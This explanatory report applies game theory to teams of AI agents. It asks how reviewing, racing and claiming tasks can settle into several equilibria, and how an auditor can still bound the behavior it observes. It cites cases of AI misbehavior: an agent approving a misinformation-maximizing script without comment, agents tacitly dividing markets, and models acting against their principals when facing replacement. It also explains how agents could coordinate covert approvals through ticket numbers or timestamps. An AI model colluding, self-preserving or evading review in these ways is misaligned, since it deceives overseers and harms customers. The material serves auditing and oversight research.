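# Multiple Equilibria Among AI Workers: What Incentives Predict and What Group Behavior Reveals About Goals

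## AI workers, incentives and equilibria

In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which no participant can gain by changing only its own part. Many situations have more than one. Drivers are equally safe whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, so their wish to avoid a crash does not determine which side they use. The same can happen when one organization uses many AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their scores and rewards may support one equilibrium in which agents work carefully and another in which they work carelessly. This makes it harder to infer the agents' goals from the group's behavior, because a bad equilibrium may result from those goals or only from each agent adjusting to the others.

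Organizations of this kind already exist, at least in laboratories. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, defines an "AI Organization" as a group of agents that take different roles, communicate, and work toward a common goal. In one such organization, a small software team, a project-manager agent split a product request into tickets and handed them to coding agents. Each coding agent wrote its part of a shared codebase and then asked another coding agent to approve it, which could accept the work or reject it with comments. The coding agents had no other way to communicate with one another.

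In this report, an AI worker is an agent with a role, tasks, and some form of score or reward. It depends on its peers, because its module is of little use if theirs fail, and they review each other. If the organization also ranks its workers, or keeps only the best-scoring ones in service, they compete as well.

Reviewers in that software team often did little more than run the existing tests before approving. In one run, where the team was building a news recommender, an agent wrote an evaluation script that maximized misinformation and sent it for approval to the agent responsible for the ranking engine. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the script without mentioning the inconsistency. Shen and colleagues interpret this as deference, though they allow that some such failures are due to limited capability. An observer who saw only the approval could explain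 it in other ways. The reviewer may have been under pressure to close tickets, may have understood its instructions to cover only its own component, or may have wanted the misinformation to go out.

### Incentive, instructed goal and own goal

Those stories differ in what the worker was responding to. An incentive is something the organization attaches to a worker's actions and results, such as a score, a bonus or continued deployment. An instructed goal is something somebody has told the worker to achieve. An own goal is something the worker pursues that neither its task nor its incentives explain.

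An AI worker's incentives can easily differ from its instructions. For example, a worker may be told to deliver a reliable payment module but be scored on how many tickets it closes. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare writing a reward to writing a contract. Nobody can list every contingency in advance, so some gap between what the designer wants and what is rewarded is unavoidable. They conclude that AI agents are optimizers, but that we cannot be sure what they are optimizing.

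Developers' stated intentions narrow the uncertainty only a little. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, includes commitments about training intent that go beyond directly measurable behavior. For instance, OpenAI says under the heading "No other objectives" that it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, a commitment that a model's outputs alone cannot confirm.

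Researchers disagree about whether today's AI systems have goals of their own. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, hold that they do, and cite simulations in which models facing replacement acted against the people they worked for. Hadfield and Koh are more cautious. They cite experiments in which language models behaved as if they had consistent preferences, but also later work that challenges the idea that those preferences are stable. Simulated threats of replacement are also unusual and very different from routine code review. The weaker term "disposition" is therefore useful. It means a stable tendency of a trained model to act in a certain way, such as a habit of agreeing with whoever asks, and it need not amount to a goal.

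Training does not select among these possibilities. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, notes that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can favor the behavior of models that seek reward, models with a bundle of context-dependent habits and models with an arbitrary long-term aim. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motivations. Even a worker that only follows incentives can cause harm. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes systems of roughly this type as trying to perform well only in ways that somebody can check, so an AI reviewer of this type would be only as strict as its audit requires.

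### The review game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. For example, two AI workers might have to approve each other's code. Each can check strictly, which takes time, or leniently, which does not. A lenient worker has time to finish its quota of other tasks and scores 3, whatever its peer does. A strict worker gives up the quota for a chance at a quality bonus of 4, which it gets only if the joint release passes an audit. The release passes only if both workers checked strictly.

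| Worker A's choice | Worker B is strict | Worker B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Lenient | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If B is strict, A gets 4 from being strict and 3 from being lenient, so A's best response is to be strict. If B is lenient, A gets 0 from being strict and 3 from being lenient, so A's best response is to be lenient. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others' actions. The review game has two equilibria in which neither worker randomizes: both strict, and both lenient. A mismatched pair is not an equilibrium because either worker could gain by switching alone. The strict worker would go from 0 to 3,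 and the lenient worker from 3 to 4.

Usually neither worker knows what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that the peer is strict. Strictness then has an expected payoff of 4*p* and leniency a certain payoff of 3, so strictness pays only if 4*p* is at least 3, that is, if *p* is at least 3/4. This is a demanding threshold. A worker that is 70 percent sure of a strict peer expects 2.8 from strict checking and does better to be lenient. One that has no idea, and treats the two cases as equally likely, expects only 2. (To talk of what a worker "expects" is shorthand for whatever in the model makes its choice depend on the peer's likely behavior.)

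When the peer is strict with probability 3/4, strictness and leniency have the same expected payoff. This yields a third equilibrium, in which each worker is strict with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 3. The equilibrium is unstable because strictness becomes the better reply if the peer is slightly more likely to be strict, and leniency does if the peer is slightly less likely to be.

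Philosophers call this structure the stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) takes it from a story in Rousseau and uses the same payoffs: a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 regardless of what the others do, two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Skyrms says rational players can reach the better outcome, but they need some trust to do so. He contrasts this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. A player therefore gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and beliefs about the other player don't matter, at least when the game is played only once.

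Multiple equilibria can also arise when workers have more than two actions to choose from. *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability* reports a laboratory experiment in which each of two human players had 20 tokens and could spend some of them to make one part of a system more reliable. When the system worked only if both parts did, a player's expected payoff was 20 − *e* + 25 × (own part's reliability) × (partner's part's reliability), where *e* is the number of tokens that player spent. This game has one equilibrium in which both players spend nothing and another in which both spend 6. In a second version, the system needed only one working part, and the equilibria were 3 tokens from each player, or 6 from one and none from the other. Similarly, an organization that needs only one careful reviewer per release could end up with one worker reviewing carefully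 and the other making no effort, and the incentives would not determine which worker does which.

Mismatched conventions can do damage even when agents' interests coincide. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on different driving conventions. One learned to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. Each convention works well among drivers who share it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

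### The incentive-only prediction

The incentive-only prediction describes what the workers would do if they cared only about their incentives, and it serves as a baseline. Suppose a reviewer approves flawed code even though rejecting it would have raised its score. The score does not explain the approval, so there is reason to look for an error, a disposition or a goal of the reviewer's own. If the score rewards approval, the same act is not evidence of any of these.

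With a single worker, incentives often predict one behavior, which serves as a baseline. Rauba and colleagues give the example of an employer who cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. The miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, hard work takes effort and earns the miner nothing extra, so the miner should shirk. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, the miner should work hard, and the employer's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433. Each pay scheme gives one prediction, so a miner who shirks under the bonus has departed from the baseline.

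The payoffs in the review game are equally explicit, but the baseline contains both mutual strictness and mutual leniency. If an auditor finds two workers approving each other's code with little scrutiny, the organization should want to fix it, but the behavior does not by itself deviate from what the incentives predict. More generally, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) write in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a given set of agents and incentives is typically consistent with many stable arrangements, some better than others.

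The lenient workers may still have goals of their own, which the model represents as additions to their payoffs. Suppose worker A values having unvetted code in the release, and this adds half a point to its payoff from leniency. Leniency is then worth 3.5 to A, and strictness is worth at least as much only if *p* is at least 7/8. Both equilibria remain, but A must be more confident that B will be strict before being strict itself. If the private value exceeds one point, A prefers leniency even when B is strict, B's best reply is to be lenient too, and mutual leniency is the only equilibrium. The approval records for that pair could look exactly like those of two ordinary workers who each expect the other to be lenient.

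The thin reviews that Shen and colleagues observed are even harder to interpret, because they gave their agents roles and a shared business goal, not individual scores. Without payoffs, there is no incentive-only prediction to compare the approvals with. Their comparison of two models does show that roles and tasks alone do not determine what a group does. In the consulting scenarios, organizations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.483 lower on ethics (on a scale from 0 to 1) than a single agent did, and with the newer Opus 4.5 the gap fell to 0.045. For the news recommender, it stayed at 0.142. Something about the agents therefore also affects group behavior, and its effect varies by task. These figures do not establish whether it is a goal, a disposition or competence.

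### Cooperative, collusive-looking, competitive

Observers seldom describe such patterns neutrally. They call them cooperative when the agents' joint behavior serves both the agents and the people they work for, collusive-looking when it benefits the agents but harms the organization or a third party, and competitive when each agent tries to gain at the others' expense. These terms describe whose interests an outcome serves, not what caused it.

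*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, classifies failures by how far the agents' objectives overlap and whether cooperation among them is desirable. Agents that share an objective but fail to work together are miscoordinating, and agents with partly different objectives that fail to cooperate are in conflict. Agents that cooperate where they ought to compete, as in a market, are colluding. So the difference between good teamwork and collusion can depend entirely on what people outside the group want. The report notes that collusion usually implies secrecy, that it may be explicit or tacit depending on whether the parties communicate, and that it is hard to speak of an intent to collude in simpler systems such as trading algorithms.

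Nearly every one of these names can describe mutual leniency in the review game. A manager who counts closed tickets sees smooth cooperation, while to the customer who receives the faulty release, the workers seem to be covering for each other. Someone who knows the payoffs will object that the workers do worse this way than under mutual strictness, since each gets 3 instead of 4. The report defines conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be improved for one agent without loss to another, so mutual leniency counts as conflict even though nobody is quarreling. If the payoff for mutual leniency rose from 3 to 5 and the rest of the table stayed the same, both equilibria would remain, but the workers would now profit at the organization's expense, and "collusive-looking" would fit even though the approvals themselves would look the same.

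Whether competition is good or bad also depends on whose interests are considered. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a whole society arrives at beneficial equilibria, and they accept that this may include competition between individuals. For example, if two AI workers sell the same service for different owners and keep undercutting each other, their customers benefit from the lower prices. If both stop, the owners may see two sensible agents that have learned to get along, while the customers may see a cartel.

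## How the same incentives support several stable outcomes

When two sellers stop undercutting each other, or two reviewers approve each other's code without reading it, they have settled into behavior that their incentives allow but do not require. To reach this outcome, the reviewers need only a bonus that depends on both of them, while the sellers have to meet repeatedly and react to what happened before.

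### Strategic complementarity

Actions are strategic complements if each worker gains more from raising its own effort when the others raise theirs. The review game has this property because a worker that checks strictly scores 3 points less than it would by being lenient if its peer is lenient, but 1 point more if its peer is strict. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, gives the example of an interdisciplinary project, where one member's hard work achieves most when the other members also work hard. If members can replace one another and each additional unit of effort adds less than the last, their actions are strategic substitutes, and each member gains less from working when somebody else already does.

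Glover works through both cases for two managers who share a project. Effort costs a manager 1, and the project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work and 0.3 if neither does. Suppose first that one manager working alone raises the probability only to 0.4. A bonus of 2.5 for each manager if the project succeeds is just enough to make mutual effort an equilibrium, because each expects 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 = 1, and a manager who slacks while the other works also expects 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. But if both slack, each expects 0.75, and one who starts working alone expects 0. Mutual slacking is therefore also an equilibrium, and it is more stable because a manager who deviates from it is worse off, while one who deviates from mutual effort is not.

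If one manager working alone achieves 0.7, the actions are substitutes. The bonus then has to be 10 to make mutual effort an equilibrium, and there are also two equilibria in which only one manager works. So both kinds of project have several equilibria. The incentives don't determine how much work gets done when the actions are complements, or who does it when they are substitutes.

Larger teams can have more equilibria. Suppose five AI workers each write one module of a release, and the release is only as good as its weakest module. Each worker chooses a level of care from 1 to 7, loses 1 point per level it chooses, and receives 2 points per level chosen by the least careful worker. If all choose the same level, a worker that goes one level lower saves 1 point but loses 2, and a worker that goes one level higher loses 1 point and gains nothing. All seven common levels are therefore equilibria,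 with payoffs per worker ranging from 1 point at the lowest level to 7 at the highest. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran a game of this type with human players, who commonly failed to reach the best equilibrium.

Economists find the same structure in arms races, bank runs, the adoption of new technology and coordination in teams (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990, *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*). Chen and Gazzale (2004) summarize what theorists have shown about learning in such games. Under many kinds of learning, including simply responding to what the others did last time, play ends up between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. If those two are far apart, as in the five-worker team, learning alone leaves a wide range of possible outcomes.

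### Repetition and the pace game

Repeating an interaction can create several equilibria even when a single round has only one. Suppose two AI workers take tasks from the same queue over many rounds. In each round, a worker can hold back, working slowly enough to test, or race, skipping tests to close more tickets than its peer. A worker that races alone wins a bonus for the lead. If both race, neither gets ahead, and the resulting bugs lower both scores.

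| Worker A's choice | Worker B holds back | Worker B races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Race | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a single round, this pace game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A gets 5 instead of 3 by racing if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race.

Now let the game continue indefinitely, and let *δ* (delta) be the weight a worker gives to the next round relative to the current one. Suppose each worker holds back until someone races, and then races forever. A worker that keeps holding back gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*). A worker that races gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back is at least as good if

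3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, that is, *δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

A worker that races gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so it refrains if the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one, *δ*, is at least half. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply once the other worker races. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium for any *δ*, because a worker that holds back against a peer that always races gets 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change what the peer does later.

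These are only two of many possibilities. If *δ* is at least about 0.62, the workers can punish a breach with just two rounds of mutual racing and then return to holding back, because the punishment takes away 2*δ* + 2*δ*², which outweighs the gain of 2. They can also take turns, with A racing alone in odd rounds and B in even ones. The worker holding back gets 0 now but 5 in the next round, and if both workers would respond to any breach by racing forever, this arrangement is stable when *δ* is at least 1/4. If *δ* is below 1/2, however, no threat can sustain holding back in every round, because a worker can always get at least 1 point per round by racing, and no punishment can push it below that.

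Whether this restraint is good teamwork or collusion depends on whether the organization needs the tests. As with mutual leniency, it can't be determined from the payoffs.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, is a general result about how many outcomes repeated play can support. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future and whose threats must be credible. A combination of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing actions over time. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In a two-player game, if the players are patient enough, any feasible combination that gives each player more than its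 minimax payoff is the outcome of some equilibrium.

In the pace game the minimax payoff is 1. The allowed outcomes therefore include equal averages anywhere between 1 and 3, and very unequal ones. For example, both workers might hold back in odd rounds and A might race alone in even rounds. A then averages about 4 and B about 1.5. B still does better than it would under endless racing. The threat of racing keeps both workers to the pattern if *δ* is at least about 0.85. Someone reading the logs might conclude that B defers to A, or that the two have different goals, although their incentives are identical.

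With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add the condition that players' payoffs must be able to vary independently enough for the group to reward those who carry out a punishment. In their example of a game that fails this condition, three players each pick one of two options, and all score 1 if the three choices match and 0 otherwise. A player can be held to 0 if the other two pick different options, but no credible equilibrium gives an average below 1/4, because nobody can be punished alone. The same problem arises in an AI team whose members all receive one team score. The team can still have several equilibria, since matching on either option is one, but its members cannot use the full range of punishments that the two-player theorem allows.

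The result also depends on what players can observe. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends it to games in which players see only a noisy public outcome and not each other's actions. The central condition is that the outcome can statistically distinguish one player's deviation from another's. A dashboard showing each worker's error rate could satisfy this condition, but one showing only the team's total might not. Hiding individual results can still leave more than one equilibrium. In the pace game, both workers can respond to a suspicious total by racing, without knowing who raced first.

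A known ending has a stronger effect. In the last round of the pace game, neither worker can lose future cooperation by racing, so both race. Restraint in the round before therefore earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If both workers know the number of rounds, racing throughout is the only equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that people often cooperate in long games with a fixed end anyway. One explanation they discuss is that cooperation can last for most of a long game if each player gives even a small probability to the other being "crazy", in the sense of carrying out threats against its own interest. By varying the type of craziness, they recover approximately the full range of outcomes that endless repetition allows. So a few models with unusual dispositions could change how a whole population of AI workers behaves, even if the rest respond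 only to their scores.

The unraveling also depends on the final rounds having only one equilibrium. Suppose the workers play one round of the pace game and then three rounds of the review game. They could agree to be strict in all three reviews if both held back, and lenient in all three if anyone raced. A worker that raced would gain 2 points and then lose 1 in each review, so both hold back even though they know when the game will end. Glover applies the same logic to a two-period contract, where the threat of a bad equilibrium in the second period keeps managers working in the first. He also raises the objection that punishers hurt themselves too when actions are complements, and that it is unclear why players who could settle on a good equilibrium would later choose a bad one. He answers that people may apply different standards after someone has broken an agreement.

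The folk theorem shows which outcomes patient players could sustain, including lopsided or wasteful ones as well as sensible ones. It doesn't show how likely each outcome is.

### What patience means for an AI worker

For a person or a firm, *δ* mostly reflects how much they value future money compared with money now. For an AI worker, *δ* depends heavily on how the organization runs the worker. If a worker gives equal weight to every round but has an 80 percent chance of meeting the same peer again after each one, its effective *δ* is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 1/2.

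The threat of future racing also works only if a record of past behavior survives and the peer can connect it to the right worker. Suppose the record has a 60 percent chance of being intact whenever the two meet again, and otherwise they start over by holding back. A worker that raced is then punished in the next round with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This probability replaces *δ* in the calculation, and because it is below 1/2, always holding back is no longer an equilibrium. Reassigning workers, clearing their memory or hiding their identities can all have this effect.

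Rauba and colleagues note that an agent acts only on the text in its context window, the limited amount a model can process at one time, so earlier events drop out unless something brings them back. Notes, review comments and the history of a shared codebase can all do that. Deleting an agent's own memory may therefore achieve little if its past approvals are still recorded under its name.

How much weight a model gives to later rounds is harder to establish. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) write in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that researchers don't clearly understand how language-model agents discount the future, and that the agents' effective patience may depend on the model, the prompt and the reward structure. In their simulated markets, agents played 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end, saw data from the previous 15 rounds and wrote plans to use in later rounds.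 They were also told to maximize long-run profit. Several of the models, all now superseded, divided the markets between them, but much of the patience that the theory requires came from the instructions and notes. A worker that is scored on each ticket separately and keeps no notes might behave differently.

Workers may not need to recognize one another if a common system directs many of them. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study AI providers that each instruct a large population of clients. After each round, a provider sees the actions in its clients' games but not which provider advised the other players. They still prove a folk theorem for the providers, showing that every feasible outcome that gives each provider more than it can guarantee itself is an approximate equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no provider could gain more than a tiny amount by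 deviating. The result applies to providers that remember past rounds and optimize for all their clients together. The paper presents optimizing this way as a possible future role for providers, since developers now typically optimize models to help one user at a time.

### Communication and shared signals

Workers that can talk may reach equilibria they would otherwise miss. In the review game, a message announcing strict checking could make the peer confident enough, at 75 percent, to be strict too. The peer has some reason to believe the message, because a lenient worker gets 3 whatever the peer does and so gains nothing by misleading it. A promise to hold back in a one-round pace game is less credible, because a worker that plans to race gets 5 if its peer believes the promise and only 1 if the peer races too. Talk alone therefore cannot make restraint an equilibrium in that game, but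 in the repeated game it can help workers agree on which pattern to follow.

A shared signal can coordinate workers without any messages. Suppose a release needs only one reviewer, and two workers, A and B, each get 4 points if at least one of them checks the code. Whoever checks loses 3 points. If they choose independently and in the same way, the equilibrium is for each to check with probability 1/4. Each then expects 1 point, and 56 percent of releases go unchecked. Now suppose both see the ticket number, and A checks odd tickets while B checks even ones. Every release gets checked, and each worker averages 2.5 points. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium because each worker acts on a signal and neither gains by deviating while the other follows it.

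If two workers must both approve a release, they could use the same ticket numbers to coordinate which changes to let through without reading them. Even if an organization blocks messages between its workers, they could still use timestamps, file names or their common codebase as signals.

Workers' choices can also be linked when they use the same model. Shaki and colleagues find that shared instructions can change the equilibria of a game played once, but only if one provider advises players in more than one role. In one example, two clients play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −5. One provider advises 90 percent of the players in each role, and another advises the rest. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other,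 and the small provider tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small provider's average −0.4.

In the example, a single provider chooses for all its clients and cares about their total payoff, so the result does not show that copies of one model will always cooperate. If an organization scores each worker separately, each copy has its own payoff to pursue, even if shared training makes the copies' choices similar.

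### Unwanted equilibria in contracts for several agents

Economists encountered this problem long before anyone deployed AI workers. In contract theory, a principal sets the pay scheme and agents work under it. With several agents, a standard approach is to find the cheapest scheme under which the desired actions form a Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (Mookherjee, 1984) takes this approach and ends by discussing problems with it. One is that a scheme may have a second equilibrium that the principal did not intend and the agents prefer.

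In Glover's numerical example, two managers each run a division, and high effort costs a manager 1. Each division has a 10 percent chance of being the only one to succeed if both managers work hard, and the same chance if both slack. If only one works hard, that manager's division is the sole success 15 percent of the time and the other's never is. The cheapest scheme that makes mutual effort an equilibrium pays a manager 10 when only that manager's division succeeds, and nothing otherwise. When both work, each expects 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, and slacking alone also yields 0. When both slack, each expects 1, and a manager who starts working alone expects only 0.5. Both managers therefore prefer the slack equilibrium. The principal pays each manager 1 on average in either equilibrium, but each division's chance of success is 70 percent when both work and 50 percent when both slack.

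In *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents*, Demski and Sappington (1984) found a similar problem when agents have private information. In Glover's presentation of their model, each of two managers knows whether its own costs are high or low, and their costs are correlated. The principal wants a low-cost manager to produce more. To discourage low-cost managers from posing as high-cost ones, the contract pays less for the smaller output when the other manager delivers the larger one. This works if the other manager is honest. But if both always produce the smaller amount, neither triggers the other's lower pay, and both are better off than if they were honest. An organization that checks one AI worker's estimate of a task's difficulty against another's could create the same problem, because each worker can safely inflate its estimate as long as the other does too.

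A principal can also create a bad equilibrium by stepping in to prevent failure. Glover considers two managers whose divisions each succeed with probability 0.8 if their manager works and 0.6 if not, again at an effort cost of 1. Headquarters rescues both divisions if both are about to fail, and the rescue counts as a success. To keep mutual effort an equilibrium, the bonus for success must rise from 5 to 6.25. But mutual slacking is then also an equilibrium, and it gives each manager 4.75, compared with 4.25 for mutual effort, because managers now earn the bonus when both divisions would have failed. A supervising agent that repairs a release only when every module is broken, and then credits all the workers, would create the same incentives.

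### When the prediction is unique

Multiple equilibria are possible only if some workers' best actions depend on what others do. An action that is best whatever the others do is called dominant, and if every worker has a dominant action, a single round has only one equilibrium. In Glover's project with complementary effort, this happens once the bonus exceeds 10. A manager then does better by working even if the partner slacks, so mutual slacking is no longer stable. That threshold is four times the bonus of 2.5 that was enough to make mutual effort one equilibrium among others.

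A dominant action for one worker can be enough to settle what both do. Suppose the organization changes the review game so that worker A gets 3.5 instead of 0 for being strict alone. A is then strict whatever B does, and B's best reply is to be strict too, provided B understands A's position. Demski and Sappington's remedy likewise makes honesty dominant for one agent and the best reply to honesty for the other. More generally, Milgrom and Roberts show that in games with strategic complementarities, the lowest and highest equilibria in which nobody randomizes are also the limits of rational play. If the two are the same, there is only one prediction, and shared signals cannot add another.

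A dominant action in each round does not guarantee a single outcome if the workers meet again. Racing is dominant in one round of the pace game, but restraint becomes possible when *δ* reaches 1/2. Glover describes a similar weakness in schemes that reward a manager for doing better than a colleague. These schemes can make effort dominant in one period, but over many periods two managers may take turns slacking so that each makes the other look good.

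Repetition no longer has this effect if each worker's score depends only on its own actions, because the other workers then have no way to reward or punish it. For example, an organization might plant known flaws in code and score each reviewer on the share it finds. If finding more flaws is worth the effort, and peers cannot affect a reviewer's score or help it in some other way, the prediction based only on incentives is that each reviewer will check carefully in every round, whatever the others do.

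## What incentives still rule out when the equilibrium is unknown

An auditor can easily test a prediction that allows only one outcome, such as careful checking by a reviewer whose score depends only on the planted flaws it finds. When scores also depend on peers, the prediction often allows several outcomes, but the auditor can still look for behavior that fits none of them.

### Set-valued predictions

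A set-valued prediction includes every outcome that could occur in some equilibrium, without specifying which one will. In the review game, if neither worker randomizes, the prediction is that both are strict or both are lenient, so a strict worker paired with a lenient one would contradict it. If the workers may randomize, a mismatch can happen by chance, so the prediction only limits how often mismatches occur. In the equilibrium where each worker is strict with probability 3/4, they occur in 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 of releases. Switching between equilibria or following shared signals cannot raise that share in the long run. An auditor who finds mismatches in 500 of 1,000 releases can therefore reject the prediction without knowing which equilibrium the workers were playing.

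Incentives rule out an action more firmly when it is dominated, meaning that another action has a higher payoff whatever the peers do. Racing dominates holding back in a single round of the pace game, so even a worker that badly misjudges its peer has no reason to hold back.

Other actions are worth taking only if a peer takes a dominated action. In the version of the review game where worker A gets 3.5 for being strict alone, leniency is dominated only for A. But B has no reason to be lenient either if it knows A's payoffs and expects A to respond to them. Game theorists call an action rationalizable if it survives this repeated removal of dominated actions. The conclusion about B is less secure than the one about A, because a lenient B may have misjudged A.

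In repeated games, the folk theorem still leaves a lower limit on long-run payoffs. In the pace game, that limit is an average of 1 point per round. A worker earns 0 points when it holds back while its peer races, and at most 5 in any other round, by racing alone. To average at least 1 point over a long record, a patient worker can therefore hold back while its peer races in at most 80 percent of rounds.

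Abito and Chen (2021), in *How much can we identify from repeated games?*, use the extreme points of the set of equilibrium payoffs to bound how often players take each action, without assuming which equilibrium they play. The bounds then restrict what the players' preferences and patience could be. A simple version of this works in the pace game, where constant restraint requires a *δ* of at least 1/2. Suppose the auditor knows that *δ* is 0.8 but suspects that a worker gets *g* extra points of private value from being the only one to race. Constant restraint then requires *δ* ≥ (2 + *g*)/(4 + *g*), so if the workers always hold back, the auditor can rule out values of *g* above 6, but not lower ones.

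### The task-claiming example

Suppose two workers see the same job in a queue, and each decides at the same moment whether to claim it. If both claim it, they duplicate the work and each loses a point.

| Worker A's choice | Worker B claims | Worker B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A gets −1, B gets −1 | A gets 2, B gets 0 |
| Stay out | A gets 0, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A worker does best to claim the job if its peer stays out, and to stay out if its peer claims it. If neither randomizes, exactly one worker takes the job in equilibrium, but the payoffs don't determine which. In a third equilibrium, both randomize. If *q* is the probability that the peer claims the job, claiming it has an expected payoff of 2(1 − *q*) − *q*, which equals the payoff from staying out when *q* is 2/3. Both workers then claim the job in 4/9 of cases, exactly one does in 4/9, and neither does in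 1/9.

Now suppose an auditor has records of a thousand such jobs but doesn't know how the workers settled each one. A may take some jobs by custom, B may take others, and both may randomize on the remaining share *m*. Clashes then occur on 4*m*/9 of all jobs, and *m*/9 go unclaimed. Since *m* cannot exceed 1, at most 44 percent of jobs end in a clash and at most 11 percent go unclaimed. Clashes must also be four times as common as unclaimed jobs, whatever *m* is.

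Shared signals loosen some of these limits. If each worker sees a different part of a signal, up to 50 percent of jobs can end in clashes or up to 20 percent can go unclaimed, and the four-to-one ratio no longer has to hold. At least 4/9 of the jobs must still have exactly one worker claiming them.

All these limits assume equilibrium. If the auditor assumes only that each worker takes rationalizable actions, the two could clash on every job, because each might keep expecting the other to stay out. It is hard to believe they would still expect this after a hundred clashes in a row, at least if they keep any record of them.

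### Bounds in place of a selection rule

Economists who study market entry have the same problem. Two airlines may each find a route profitable only if the other stays out, and the researcher sees who flies the route but not the profits. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes two older approaches. Some researchers studied only what all equilibria have in common, such as the number of firms that enter. Others assumed a selection rule, for instance that the incumbent moves first.

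Counting entrants works only if firms are fairly similar. With one large firm and two small ones, the large firm may enter alone in one equilibrium and the two small ones together in another. A queue with one fast AI worker and two slow ones could have the same two equilibria.

Another approach makes no assumption about how an equilibrium is selected. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) distinguishes incoherent models from incomplete ones. As Molinari explains, an incoherent model has no consistent way to get from the circumstances to an outcome, while an incomplete model has several. A game with multiple equilibria is incomplete, but it can still restrict the data.

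Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, bound the probability of each outcome without assuming which equilibrium is played. The probability is at least the chance that the outcome is the only equilibrium, and at most the chance that it is an equilibrium, whether or not there are others.

To see how this works, suppose the jobs in the queue differ. For each worker, a quarter are worth refusing whatever the peer does, a quarter are worth claiming whatever the peer does, and the remaining half have the payoffs in the table. The workers know which kind each job is for both of them, the auditor knows only the shares, and the two workers' kinds are independent. Leaving randomization aside, "A alone" is the only equilibrium in two cases:

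- B refuses the job and A doesn't, which has probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.
- A claims the job regardless and it is an ordinary one for B, which has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Together these make up 31 percent of jobs. Another 25 percent are ordinary for both workers, and either could take them. A should therefore be the only claimant on 31 to 56 percent of jobs. If the true figure is 70 percent, no selection rule can reconcile it with the assumed payoffs.

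Researchers usually don't know the payoffs, so they keep every set of payoffs whose bounds contain the observed frequencies. Econometricians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the payoffs to a range of possibilities rather than a single value. Molinari notes that with two firms that don't randomize, these bounds use all the information in the model. With more firms or more actions, the bounds can retain some payoffs that a fuller analysis would exclude.

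The remaining set can still be informative. Ciliberto and Tamer applied the method to 2,742 US airline markets, each a trip between two airports, and let the selection rule differ between markets. They found that the large carriers American, Delta and United affected competitors' profits differently than Southwest and the low-cost carriers did, and that an airline with a larger presence at an airport reduced its competitors' profits more.

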